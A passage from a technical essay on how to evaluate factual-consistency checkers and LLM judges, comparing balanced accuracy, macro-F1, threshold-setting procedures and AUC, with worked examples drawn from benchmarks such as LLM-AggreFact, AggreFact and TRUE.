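Collot and colleagues also tested the measures in 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three judges and five systems. The simulation drew each judge's TPR and false-positive rate at random between 0 and 1, and each system's true violation rate between 1 and 50 percent. Every judge then rated 200 responses per system, and the judge that put the most pairs of systems in the right order counted as the best. Separately, each measure picked a judge from its results on 800 labelled examples. (The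 paper's appendix gives 2,000 for both numbers and refers to the same results.)

| Measure used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The last column is the share of pairs that the chosen judge got wrong and the best judge would have got right. This share was twice as high when the judge was chosen by accuracy as when it was chosen by balanced accuracy, and nearly three times as high when it was chosen by F1. Balanced accuracy's advantage grew when violations were rare in the labelled set. Between a balanced set and one with violations in 0.5 to 5 percent of the examples, the share more than doubled for accuracy but rose only slightly for balanced accuracy. Adding labels beyond the first one or two thousand made little difference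 to any of the measures.

The simulation's results depend heavily on how it draws its judges. If TPR and the false-positive rate are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, half of all judges are worse than guessing, and only one in eight has a balanced accuracy above 75 percent. Much of the task is then avoiding terrible judges. Someone choosing a factuality metric usually has to pick among several that all score between 70 and 80 percent, and the simulation provides little evidence about that choice. Differences in noise, like those between the two judges in the second case, could also matter more there than a small difference in J.

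### What the two kinds of error cost

Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, so an individual error counts for more when it falls in the smaller class. On RAGTruth, where about 92 percent of claims are consistent, accepting one inconsistent claim lowers the score as much as wrongly rejecting about 12 consistent ones. On REVEAL, where most claims are inconsistent, wrongly rejecting one consistent claim lowers the score more than accepting three inconsistent ones. How much each kind of error matters to a user presumably doesn't change this way from dataset to dataset.

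In the 8.3 percent case, Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as raising a false alarm. Plain accuracy gives the two errors equal weight. Balanced accuracy gives a missed violation about 11 times the weight of a false alarm, because there are about 11 harmless responses per violation. Neither weighting is based on an estimate of the harm the errors cause.

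*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) opens with a factory manager choosing between two classifiers that predict how long an electronic component will last. Most of the usual measures favour the second classifier. When the manager asks how anyone knows these measures are appropriate, the developers answer that they are widely used. The story's figures give a balanced accuracy of 62 percent for the first classifier and 75 percent for the second. But the first recognises 70 percent of the short-lived components and the second only 64 percent. The first classifier would be cheaper to use if mistaking a short-lived component for a durable one cost more than about five times as much as the opposite mistake.

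Balanced accuracy can be defended as a neutral default for a public benchmark, since the same error harms some users more than others, often by an unknown amount. That is a reasonable case for using it on a leaderboard, but a weak one for a company that knows how much harm its own errors do. Collot and colleagues note that a safety team, for example, may care most about catching violations. Users like these should weight each type of error by its harm and by how often it will occur, rather than use the balanced score.

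### When the error rates change with the data

In the table of one metric on three datasets, only the number of claims of each kind changed. Real datasets also differ in how hard their claims are, which changes TPR and TNR too. In Godbole and Jia's figures for the validation split of LLM-AggreFact, GPT-4-turbo rejected 85.5 percent of the inconsistent claims in FactCheck-GPT but only 28.8 percent of those in AggreFact-CNN. Its TPR ranged from 68.5 percent on ExpertQA to 97.8 percent on AggreFact-CNN.

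The share of errors a metric catches can change even when the class balance hardly does. Roughly a fifth of the summary sentences are inconsistent in both halves of TofuEval, the interviews and the meetings, but GPT-4-turbo caught 41 percent of them in the interviews and 70 percent in the meetings.

Class balance and difficulty may also change together. As text generators improve, their obvious mistakes presumably disappear first. The share of consistent claims then rises while the remaining errors become harder to find, so a metric's TNR would fall on newer text. Balanced accuracy would correctly fall too, but a score from an older dataset wouldn't predict the score on newer text.

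The derivation of J depends on an even stronger condition, that a judge makes errors at the same rates on every system it compares. Collot and colleagues list this as a limitation because LLM judges sometimes favour the output of related models. Suppose two systems are each inconsistent 20 percent of the time, and a judge has a TPR of 90 percent on both but catches 70 percent of one system's errors and only 50 percent of the other's. It would report error rates of 22 and 18 percent, even though the true rates are equal.

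These limitations are not a reason to go back to accuracy or F1, which depend on the class balance as well as on the two rates that determine balanced accuracy.

### Opposite errors behind the same score

Because balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, it can hide which one is low. Godbole and Jia's clearest example is ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. On this dataset, GPT-4-turbo had a TPR of 68.5 percent and a TNR of 53.1 percent, while Bespoke-7B, a small fine-tuned checker, had a TPR of 53.2 percent and a TNR of 66.8 percent. Their balanced accuracies were nearly the same, at 60.8 and 60.0 percent.

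About 80 percent of ExpertQA's test claims are consistent. On 1,000 claims with that balance, GPT-4-turbo would reject 358, including 252 by mistake, and miss 94 errors. Bespoke-7B would reject 508, including 374 by mistake, and miss 66 errors. The two would have nearly the same balanced accuracy, the measure the leaderboard uses, but GPT-4-turbo would put the error rate at 36 percent and Bespoke-7B at 51 percent, when the true rate was 20 percent.

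Metrics with similar scores can also reject different claims. Godbole and Jia compared two metrics whose average balanced accuracies were only about a point apart. On five of their 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one metric were rejected by both.

The pattern also appears in current models. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran several judges on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, of which 943 contained a hallucination. The decision models pplx and jev and the general-purpose LLM gpt-6-sol scored within 0.2 points of each other.

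| Judge | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | 82.1% |

gpt-6-sol would be the obvious choice of the three for filtering responses before publication if a person could check every flagged response. If flagged responses were deleted automatically, pplx would delete far fewer good answers but would let nearly a third of the hallucinations through.

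One remedy is to replace the arithmetic mean of the two rates with the geometric mean, which Opitz points out is just as independent of class balance and penalises lopsided results. On the RAGTruth figures, it gives 82.4 percent for jev, 81.9 for gpt-6-sol and 81.4 for pplx, so jev, whose two rates are closest, ranks first. But like balanced accuracy, the geometric mean can't distinguish between judges whose two rates are swapped. On ExpertQA, where the rates of GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B are roughly swapped, it gives them 60.3 and 59.6 percent.

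It is better to publish both of the rates that balanced accuracy averages. Godbole and Jia recommend this, and Liu and colleagues ask for both error rates by type of hallucination. Collot and colleagues advise readers to inspect the full table of verdicts, but they still prefer a single number for choosing a judge, because one judge often does better on one rate and worse on the other. That is true, but someone has to decide how much each rate matters, and averaging them gives them equal weight without making that decision explicit.

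### Who still uses macro-F1, and why

Opitz reviewed 42 overview papers from recent shared tasks, contests in which teams build systems for the same language-processing problem, and found that macro-F1 was the most common measure. Only about 11 percent of the papers gave a sensible argument for their choice of measure. Fewer than a quarter printed a formula, which matters because two different formulas are called macro-F1, and their results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

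Papers usually choose macro-F1 because their classes are unequal in size. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) sorts claims into five classes and uses macro-F1 so that a system "cannot score well merely by serving the majority class." Balanced accuracy, which for five classes averages the share of each class that the system gets right, would prevent this equally well.

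Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give a similar reason for using it on claims from 14 datasets, eleven of them from LLM-AggreFact. But there was little imbalance to correct, because they had already balanced the labels, with 872 supported claims and 869 unsupported ones. After they fixed wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims, 56 percent were supported. At that balance, the metric with a TPR of 90 percent and a TNR of 70 percent would have a macro-F1 of 80.5 percent and a balanced accuracy of 80.0 percent, so their choice probably did no harm.

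Some teams choose a metric to suit the data. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used plain accuracy on HaluEval, where each of 1,500 questions has one correct and one hallucinated answer. Because the classes are equal in size, plain and balanced accuracy are the same. They added macro-F1 for a set of 150 final answers, of which 99 were labelled correct, 25 incorrect and 26 as giving no answer. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, reported balanced accuracy for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary contains a hallucination, and macro-F1 for ratings on several levels.

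A better argument for macro-F1 than class imbalance is that it takes precision into account. Opitz suggests that macro-F1 may be popular because it rewards a classifier both for recognising every class and for predicting each class about as often as it occurs. Balanced accuracy does not account for the second. Hobbs and Hinson's checker has a balanced accuracy of about 88 percent on RAGTruth, although about two in three of its rejections are false alarms. Its macro-F1 on the same verdicts would be about 70 percent, which gives a reviewer some warning that many of its rejections will be wrong.

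Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 can rank judges quite differently. In another of Liu, Xue and colleagues' tests, where judges had to detect responses that contradict real-world facts, the decision model gpt-6-luna came third of six by balanced accuracy and last by macro-F1. About 21 percent of the responses contained such an error.

Macro-F1 therefore makes sense for a single dataset whose class balance resembles that of the text the metric will later check. It suits a collection like LLM-AggreFact much less well. The share of consistent claims there ranges from 23 to 92 percent across datasets, largely because of how each team gathered its data, and these differences would affect every macro-F1 score.

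Publishing TPR and TNR would serve both kinds of reader. Opitz notes that anyone who knows these rates and can estimate a new dataset's class balance can calculate the precision to expect there, as long as the rates hold. An old precision score is not enough to recover the rates on new data.

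## Who sets the threshold, and how much does it change the result?

Balanced accuracy is calculated from verdicts, so a metric that returns scores needs a threshold to convert them. In the ten-claim example that included Schlafly's summary, a threshold of 0.5 gave a balanced accuracy of 79 percent. A threshold of 0.75 would give 62.5 percent on the same scores, because the metric would reject two more consistent claims without catching any more errors.

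### Three procedures

In SummaC, Laban and colleagues gave each metric a separate threshold for each of six datasets. The tester runs the metric on a dataset's validation split, picks the threshold that gives the best agreement with the human labels, and applies it unchanged to the test split. The metric's overall result is the plain average of its six balanced accuracies.

In AggreFact, Tang and colleagues divided the data further, by dataset and by the age of the system that wrote the summary, which gives up to 19 thresholds per metric. They also defined a second setting that uses one threshold per metric and covers only summaries by the newest group of systems, such as BART and PEGASUS.

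LLM-AggreFact uses no labels to set the threshold. The tester takes the midpoint of the metric's scale:

threshold = (lowest possible score + highest possible score) / 2

The threshold is 0.5 for most metrics. *MiniCheck* uses this rule so that checkers can work on new tasks without tuning. It also reports that most checkers give scores near the ends of the scale, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

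In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) call a threshold tuned on the test claims an "oracle" threshold and treat its result only as an upper bound. For their main results they used cross-validation, which needs no separate validation split. They divided their data into three parts, chose the threshold on two, applied it to the third, and repeated this until every example had a verdict.

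With enough labels, tuning the threshold on the test claims may inflate the result only slightly. *TRUE* reports accuracy on both the examples used for tuning and fresh test examples. Over four datasets, its three best metrics scored 0.4 to 0.9 points higher on the tuning examples. The smallest tuning set had 671 examples.

### What the tester maximises

The tester also has to decide what makes one threshold better than another. If the final result is balanced accuracy, the natural rule is to pick the threshold that maximises it, which also maximises Youden's J. *TRUE* instead maximises the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates, √(TPR × TNR).

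In the ten-claim example both rules choose the same range. Any threshold from 0.44 to just under 0.62 gives the same verdicts, and no other threshold does better on either measure. But the rules can disagree. Suppose a validation split has 20 consistent and 20 inconsistent claims, and the tester is choosing between two thresholds:

| Threshold | Consistent claims accepted | Inconsistent claims rejected | Youden's J | Geometric mean |
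|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.55 | 74.2% |
| 0.6 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0.50 | 75.0% |

Youden's J is highest at a threshold of 0.4, and the geometric mean of TPR and TNR is highest at 0.6. The geometric mean penalises lopsided rates, so it can peak where TPR and TNR are closer together but their sum is slightly lower. Balanced accuracy is half that sum, so a tester who chooses the threshold by geometric mean may report a balanced accuracy a few points below the maximum. *TRUE* reports plain accuracy, which neither rule maximises.

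*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) tested its own citation checker, which accepts a citation as genuine if the title matches closely enough, at three similarity thresholds on 115 citations. At 80 percent similarity, the checker accepted 24 fabricated citations and rejected one genuine one. At 90 percent, it accepted 8 and rejected 3, which raised accuracy from 78 to 90 percent. At 95 percent, accuracy was the same as at 90, but the checker rejected more genuine citations. The researchers chose 90 percent. The published figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 91 percent at that threshold and about 88 percent at 95, which would favour the same choice.

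### Separate thresholds and a single one in AggreFact

When Tang and colleagues tuned thresholds separately for CNN/DailyMail and XSum, the average threshold was higher on CNN/DailyMail for every metric. Metrics tend to give XSum's heavily rephrased summaries low scores even when the summaries are consistent with the article. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay closer to the article's wording, so even a small departure may indicate an error. The team warned that using a single threshold for both datasets could lead to poor results on at least one.

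The table shows balanced accuracy on summaries by the newest systems. DAE checks the grammatical relations between words in the summary against the article, and QAFactEval is a question-answering metric. SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv are entailment metrics that combine sentence scores in different ways.

| Metric | CNN/DM, separate thresholds | CNN/DM, single threshold | XSum, separate thresholds | XSum, single threshold |
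|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3 | 61.0 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| QuestEval | 63.7 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 59.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 67.8 | 65.9 | 63.9 |
| DAE | 59.4 | 65.4 | 73.1 | 70.2 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 66.2 | 56.3 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 49.7 | 52.5 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

On CNN/DailyMail, SummaC-Conv falls from first to last among the five scored metrics when a single threshold replaces separate ones. QuestEval does 6.5 points better with the single threshold, which is odd because more tuning should help.

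Something besides the threshold changed between the two settings. With a yes-or-no prompt, ChatGPT has no threshold, yet its score on CNN/DailyMail fell by 9.9 points, more than SummaC-Conv's 9.3. Both settings use the same 559 test summaries but seem to combine them differently. The result for separate thresholds is an average of the balanced accuracies on four datasets, weighted by size, while the single-threshold result seems to be one balanced accuracy calculated over all 559 summaries. ChatGPT scored 78.3 percent on the 200 summaries from SummEval but only 51.9 percent on those from FRANK and 60.3 percent on those from CLIFF. Probably few of the SummEval summaries were inconsistent, so ChatGPT's answers on those few affected the weighted average much more than the single balanced accuracy.

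Polytope, the fourth dataset, adds another distortion. It contributes only 34 test summaries, and every metric's score on them is a whole number of thirty-fourths, from 6/34 for QuestEval to 33/34 for SummaC-ZS, as one would expect if all 34 had the same human label. In that case, balanced accuracy is only a true positive rate or a true negative rate, and a metric could score 100 percent by giving every summary that label. The validation split is just as small, so the tuned threshold may be close to arbitrary. Without Polytope, QuestEval's average with separate thresholds would be 66.7 percent instead of 63.7.

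The CNN/DailyMail columns are therefore poor evidence about thresholds. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) repeated both settings and added AlignScore, a fine-tuned checker. AlignScore also scored higher on CNN/DailyMail with a single threshold, at 62.5 percent against 53.4 in the other setting, but this is poor evidence for the same reason.

The comparison is cleaner on XSum because both versions of ChatGPT scored almost the same there in the two settings. With a single threshold, four of the five scored metrics lost between 2.0 and 2.9 points, and SummaC-ZS gained 0.3. Separate thresholds probably raised most metrics' scores by two or three points, far less than the change in SummaC-Conv's score on CNN/DailyMail suggests.

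### Tuned and fixed thresholds on LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* provides a better test because it averages results over the same ten datasets in the same way with and without tuning. The table compares results using thresholds tuned on each dataset with results using a threshold fixed at the midpoint. T5-NLI-Mixed is a large entailment model, and the three MiniCheck models differ mainly in their underlying language model.

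| Metric | Tuned | Fixed | Loss without tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 0.4 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 73.8 | 72.6 | 1.2 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 73.7 | 72.7 | 1.0 |
| AlignScore | 72.2 | 70.4 | 1.8 |
| SummaC-Conv | 71.3 | 62.1 | 9.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 70.4 | 67.9 | 2.5 |
| QAFactEval | 69.4 | 66.5 | 2.9 |
| DAE | 68.5 | 64.9 | 3.6 |
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 62.9 | 61.0 | 1.9 |

Every metric did worse on average without tuning the threshold, but the ranking changed little. SummaC-Conv fell from fifth to eighth of nine, and apart from that, only two nearly tied MiniCheck models swapped places. The gaps between metrics changed more. MiniCheck-FT5 led AlignScore by 2.9 points with tuning and by 4.3 without it, and the paper's main comparison uses the larger figure.

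Much of the loss for older metrics came from AggreFact-CNN. AlignScore scored 52.4 percent there at the fixed threshold of 0.5, barely better than guessing, and 62.6 percent with a tuned threshold. Tuning raised SummaC-ZS from 51.1 to 63.0 percent. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that CNN/DailyMail needs higher thresholds. At 0.5, these metrics were presumably accepting nearly every summary.

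Tuning the threshold doesn't always help, since the best threshold on the validation split may do worse on the test split than an untuned one. Tuning lowered MiniCheck-FT5's score on four of the ten datasets, though never by more than a point.

The choice of threshold also affects how much a new training method appears to improve a checker. MiniCheck reports results for a version of MiniCheck-FT5 trained without the paper's synthetic examples. This version scored 59.9 percent at the fixed threshold of 0.5, which was 14.8 points below the full model. With tuned thresholds it scored 69.1 percent, and the gap shrank to 6.0 points. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore came from making 0.5 a suitable threshold. That helps anyone who runs the checker as supplied, but it doesn't make the checker better at telling consistent and inconsistent claims apart.

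All the models in these two comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and recent evidence from related tasks is mixed. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a detector with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.5. The detector's score changed by at most 1.7 points on four maths and science benchmarks and by 3.4 points on a financial one. The paper concludes that the exact threshold does not matter much, but it tested only a narrow range, and 3.4 points is more than AlignScore lost without tuning.

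*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested how well thresholds transfer between datasets for methods that score the reliability of each claim in a long answer. Using a threshold tuned on the other dataset lowered F1 by at most 0.028. But a threshold tuned for one scoring method may not suit another, according to the paper, because their scores are distributed differently. A single midpoint rule for every metric does not account for those differences.

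### Which result to use

A tuned result estimates how well a metric can work for someone who has labelled examples like the text to be checked, such as a company that has labelled several hundred of its chatbot's answers. But separate thresholds also assume that the user knows which dataset a new claim resembles and, for AggreFact, roughly how old the system that wrote it is, so few users could choose among 19 of them.

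A fixed threshold shows how well a metric would work for a new user without labels, which is a good reason for LLM-AggreFact's rule. But the midpoint of a scale has no special meaning. A developer who finds that a metric works best at 0.3 could stretch the scale before release so that 0.3 becomes 0.5. The metric would still put all claims in the same order, but its result at the fixed threshold would improve. Developers who know the rule can prepare for it, while those who built older metrics such as SummaC-Conv had no reason to.

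For a public leaderboard, a better default would be to let each developer choose one threshold on the development data and use it for every test dataset. This wouldn't penalise a metric for scoring on an unusual scale or require labels from the user. The developer should choose the threshold with the highest average balanced accuracy across datasets. If it were tuned on all the claims pooled together, the threshold could depend mostly on RAGTruth, the largest dataset.

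Even a well-chosen threshold suits only the purpose it was tuned for. Godbole and Jia, for example, found that tuning for balanced accuracy worsened estimates of other systems' error rates.

### Prompts in place of thresholds

Yang and colleagues argue that ChatGPT-based metrics are at a disadvantage because they have no threshold to tune. AggreFact partly tests this claim. Tang and colleagues also tried prompts that asked ChatGPT for a score from 0 to 100 or from one to five stars, and tuned thresholds for both. On XSum summaries by the newest systems, these prompts scored 53.6 and 57.7 percent with separate thresholds, while the plain yes-or-no prompt scored 62.6 percent, so tuning did not make up for any accuracy ChatGPT lost by giving scores.

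The wording of the prompt can matter more than a threshold. AggreFact's two yes-or-no prompts define consistency in the same words and differ only in whether ChatGPT must explain its reasoning before answering. Asking for reasoning lowered its score from 62.6 to 56.0 percent on XSum, and from 66.2 to 49.7 percent on CNN/DailyMail with the weighted average.

More capable models are still sensitive to the instructions in a prompt. Valjakka and colleagues ran seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness. The judges saw a short reference answer to each question. The stricter of two prompts told them to flag anything the reference did not support, and the more lenient one told them to flag only contradictions and false specific claims. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers that it is Canberra and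 that parliament moved there in 1927. If the reference says only "Canberra", a judge following the stricter prompt would flag this true answer. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the more lenient prompt agreed better with the human labels and reduced the excess of false alarms. The stricter wording affected some of the most capable judges more than others.

The stricter prompt would be right for a metric that checks consistency with a source. The result is a reason to match the prompt to the rule the annotators followed. That is difficult on a collection such as LLM-AggreFact, where different teams wrote the rules. Using one prompt for all its datasets is the same kind of compromise as using one threshold.

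Some judges have both a prompt and a threshold. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026), a study outside factuality, four models scored 1,047 videos for relevance, and a threshold of 0.5 corresponded to each model's own decision to keep or discard a video. At 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 93.5 percent of the relevant videos, and about 20 percent of the videos it kept were relevant. A tuned threshold raised precision to about 29 percent but reduced the share of relevant videos found to 60.4 percent. F1 rose only from 0.33 to 0.39, although the model missed about six times as many relevant videos.

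A prompt is harder to tune than a threshold. Once a metric has scored the validation split, a tester can try a hundred thresholds with little extra computation, but each new prompt means running the judge on every claim again. Raising a threshold never raises TPR or lowers TNR, whereas a new prompt can improve both rates or worsen both. A ban on threshold tuning doesn't restrict prompt tuning, so a leaderboard can compare a judge whose developer tried many prompts on the development data with a checker that has to use a threshold of 0.5.

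## What does the area under the ROC curve measure, and when does it mislead?

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well a metric ranks consistent claims above inconsistent ones, without fixing a threshold. Balanced accuracy does depend on the threshold, and changing it can move a metric's balanced accuracy by several points while its scores stay the same. A metric can therefore have a high AUC and still give poor verdicts at a particular threshold.

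### From six scores to a curve

Suppose a metric scores three consistent claims 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three inconsistent claims 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. A tester sets the threshold so high that the metric accepts nothing, then lowers it so that the metric accepts one more claim at a time. At each step the tester records the TPR and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of inconsistent claims that the metric accepts, or 1 − TNR.

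| Lowest score accepted | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50.0% |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 66.7% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 | 83.3% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 | 66.7% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. With so few claims, it looks like a staircase. Each inconsistent claim takes up a third of the plot's width, and the curve's height over that third is the share of consistent claims with a higher score. That share is one third for the inconsistent claim at 0.8 and 100 percent for the other two, so the area under the curve is (1/3 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 7/9, or 77.8 percent.

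The area is also the share of correctly ordered pairs. Three consistent and three inconsistent claims make nine pairs, and in seven of them the consistent claim has the higher score. Both mistakes involve the inconsistent claim at 0.8, which outranks the consistent claims at 0.7 and 0.4. For a random consistent claim and a random inconsistent one,

AUC = P(the consistent claim scores higher) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

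Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent on average, and a perfect ordering gives 100 percent. Halving or squaring all six scores would leave the AUC at 77.8 percent, because only their order matters. Like balanced accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the class balance.

The two claims in a pair usually have different source documents. A high AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that a metric can pick the better of two summaries of the same article, the task CoGenSumm was designed for.

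### Why TRUE chose it, and what it found

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested factuality metrics by correlating their average scores for whole systems with human ratings. *TRUE* argues that such correlations reveal little about how often a metric is right about a single text. It recommends the AUC because this measure works on single examples, needs no threshold and can compare metrics with different scales. The AUC is also the same whether "consistent" or "inconsistent" is the positive class.

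Three metrics scored well above the rest. ANLI, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, had an average AUC of 81.5 percent. SummaC-ZS had 81.4 and Q², a question-answering metric, had 80.7. The next best, BARTScore, had 72.2. These averages cover nine datasets and leave out VitaminC and FEVER, because SummaC-ZS was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER.

The entailment metrics led on six of the eleven datasets and Q² on four, which suggested that the two kinds of metric caught different errors. Averaging the scores of the three leading metrics raised the AUC to 86.0 percent. Using a larger model also helped, since a smaller version of ANLI reached only 76.8 percent.

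On the remaining dataset, BEGIN, measuring how many words a reply shared with its source gave an AUC of 86.4 percent, higher than any of the three leading metrics. Consistent replies in BEGIN shared far more words with their sources than inconsistent ones did, so a metric could do well without checking any facts.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because all the models date from 2022 or earlier. The case for the AUC is also weaker now, since many current metrics are LLM judges that return no scores to rank.

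### Judges that give only verdicts

A tester can still calculate an AUC for a yes-or-no judge by treating "consistent" as a score of 1 and "inconsistent" as 0. A random pair is then in the right order if the judge accepts the consistent claim and rejects the inconsistent one, which happens with probability TPR × TNR. If the judge accepts both or rejects both, the pair is a tie and counts half:

AUC = TPR × TNR + ½ × [TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR] = (TPR + TNR) / 2

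A judge that gives only verdicts has a single point on the ROC graph. Its ROC curve is two straight lines that meet at that point, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy.

This number usually understates the judge's quality when compared with the AUC of a metric that returns scores. Suppose a metric's scores for consistent and inconsistent claims follow two bell curves of equal width, and its AUC is 80 percent. The best threshold then gives a balanced accuracy of about 72 percent. If the developer released only the verdicts at that threshold, the AUC would also fall to about 72 percent, although the underlying model was the same.

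Replacing scores with accept-or-reject verdicts can occasionally raise the AUC. If the six-claim metric accepted every claim scoring 0.4 or higher, its AUC would rise from 77.8 to 83.3 percent. The inconsistent claim at 0.8 would then tie with all three consistent claims. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the three ties would add 1.5, whereas the original scores gave one correct pair and two mistakes, which added only 1.

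### Pooling claims from several datasets

A metric can rank claims perfectly within each dataset and still do badly when the datasets are pooled. Suppose one dataset has a consistent claim scored 0.9 and an inconsistent one scored 0.7, and another has a consistent claim scored 0.5 and an inconsistent one scored 0.3. The AUC is 100 percent on each. Pooling the claims gives four pairs of a consistent and an inconsistent claim, and one pair is in the wrong order because the inconsistent claim at 0.7 outranks the consistent claim at 0.5, so the pooled AUC is 75 percent. No single threshold gives a balanced accuracy above 75 percent either, although a separate threshold for each dataset would give 100 percent on both.

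Pooling can also make a useless metric look good. Take two datasets of equal size, one with 90 percent consistent claims and the other with 10 percent. A metric that gives every claim in the first a score of 0.8 and every claim in the second a score of 0.2 has an AUC of 50 percent on each. Its pooled AUC is 90 percent, because most of the consistent claims are in the dataset it scores higher.

Something like this probably happened within FRANK, which mixes summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. *TRUE* reports an AUC of 78.0 percent on FRANK for BLEU, a metric that counts short phrases shared with the source. On the other four news datasets, each drawn from one of these collections, BLEU's AUC was between 48.6 and 63.9 percent. BLEU could do well on FRANK largely by separating XSum's summaries, which are heavily rephrased and more error-prone, from the rest.

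To study the effect of source length, *TRUE* pooled ten datasets, grouped the examples by length and calculated an AUC for each group. All three leading metrics did worse on sources longer than about 200 words. But the long and short groups contained different datasets with different class balances, so length may not explain the whole decline.

An AUC for each dataset avoids these distortions, but it doesn't show whether one threshold would work for all of them.

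### Opitz's test of AUC against accuracy

Anyone who uses a metric to filter text must choose a threshold. In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) suspected that good thresholds are harder to find for some metrics than for others, which would make the AUC a poor guide to their accuracy in practice.

He tested eleven metrics on the nine datasets behind the averages in *TRUE*. For each dataset in turn, he used the labels of the other eight to fit a logistic curve:

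p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

This converts a metric's score into an estimated probability that the claim is consistent. Each claim in the remaining dataset counted as consistent if this probability was above 0.5, and accuracy was the share of these verdicts that matched the human labels. The procedure tests how well a metric would work for a user who has labelled data, but none from the text to be checked.

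Ranking the metrics by average accuracy instead of average AUC moved Q² from third to first, with 75.0 percent, and ANLI from first to second, with 74.0 percent. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings of generated text, fell from sixth to tenth, and BARTScore from fifth to eighth. Opitz concludes that benchmarks shouldn't rely on the AUC alone.

The conclusion is sound, but the change at the top is weak evidence for it. Opitz used plain accuracy, and this matters most on MNBM, where only 10.2 percent of the summaries are consistent. BLEU ranked last there by AUC (49.3 percent) but second by accuracy (89.8 percent). A program that called every summary inconsistent would also get 89.8 percent, so BLEU's rise comes from the class balance, not from a good threshold.

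The same thing happened to ANLI. It had the highest AUC on MNBM, 77.9 percent, but ranked tenth by accuracy at 73.6 percent, far behind metrics that seem to have rejected everything. The table shows how leaving out MNBM affects the four leading metrics.

| Metric | AUC, nine datasets | Accuracy, nine datasets | AUC without MNBM | Accuracy without MNBM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ANLI | 81.5 | 74.0 | 81.9 | 74.1 |
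| SummaC-ZS | 81.4 | 73.6 | 82.7 | 71.7 |
| Q² | 80.7 | 75.0 | 82.2 | 73.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 80.0 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 70.8 |

Without the MNBM dataset, ANLI overtakes Q² on accuracy but falls behind both Q² and SummaC-ZS on AUC. Accuracy and AUC still give different rankings, but the metrics they rank differently have changed. Neither ranking of the top three is stable enough to show which metric is best.

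Opitz also reported Cohen's kappa, on which Q² and ANLI tied at 40.7, where 100 is perfect. *TRUE* tuned thresholds on each dataset itself instead of borrowing them, and Q² still beat ANLI on accuracy, by 75.7 to 74.7 percent.

BLEURT, further down the ranking, is better evidence for Opitz's argument. Its AUC on FRANK was 82.8 percent, but its accuracy was 66.8 percent, exactly the share of FRANK's summaries that are inconsistent. Its accuracy also matches the share of inconsistent summaries on the other four news datasets, so with a threshold chosen on other data, it apparently rejected all or almost all summaries. On SummEval, where most summaries are consistent, its accuracy was therefore only 18.4 percent. Its balanced accuracy would have been about 50 percent on all five datasets. Someone who chose BLEURT for its AUC on FRANK and used that threshold would have rejected nearly every summary,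 including the consistent ones.

Part of the problem is how Opitz set the threshold. About 59 percent of the claims in the nine datasets are inconsistent, and a logistic fit takes this into account. If a metric's scores are only weakly related to consistency, the estimated probability that a claim is consistent may never reach 0.5, and every claim is then rejected. A threshold tuned for balanced accuracy would make this less likely.

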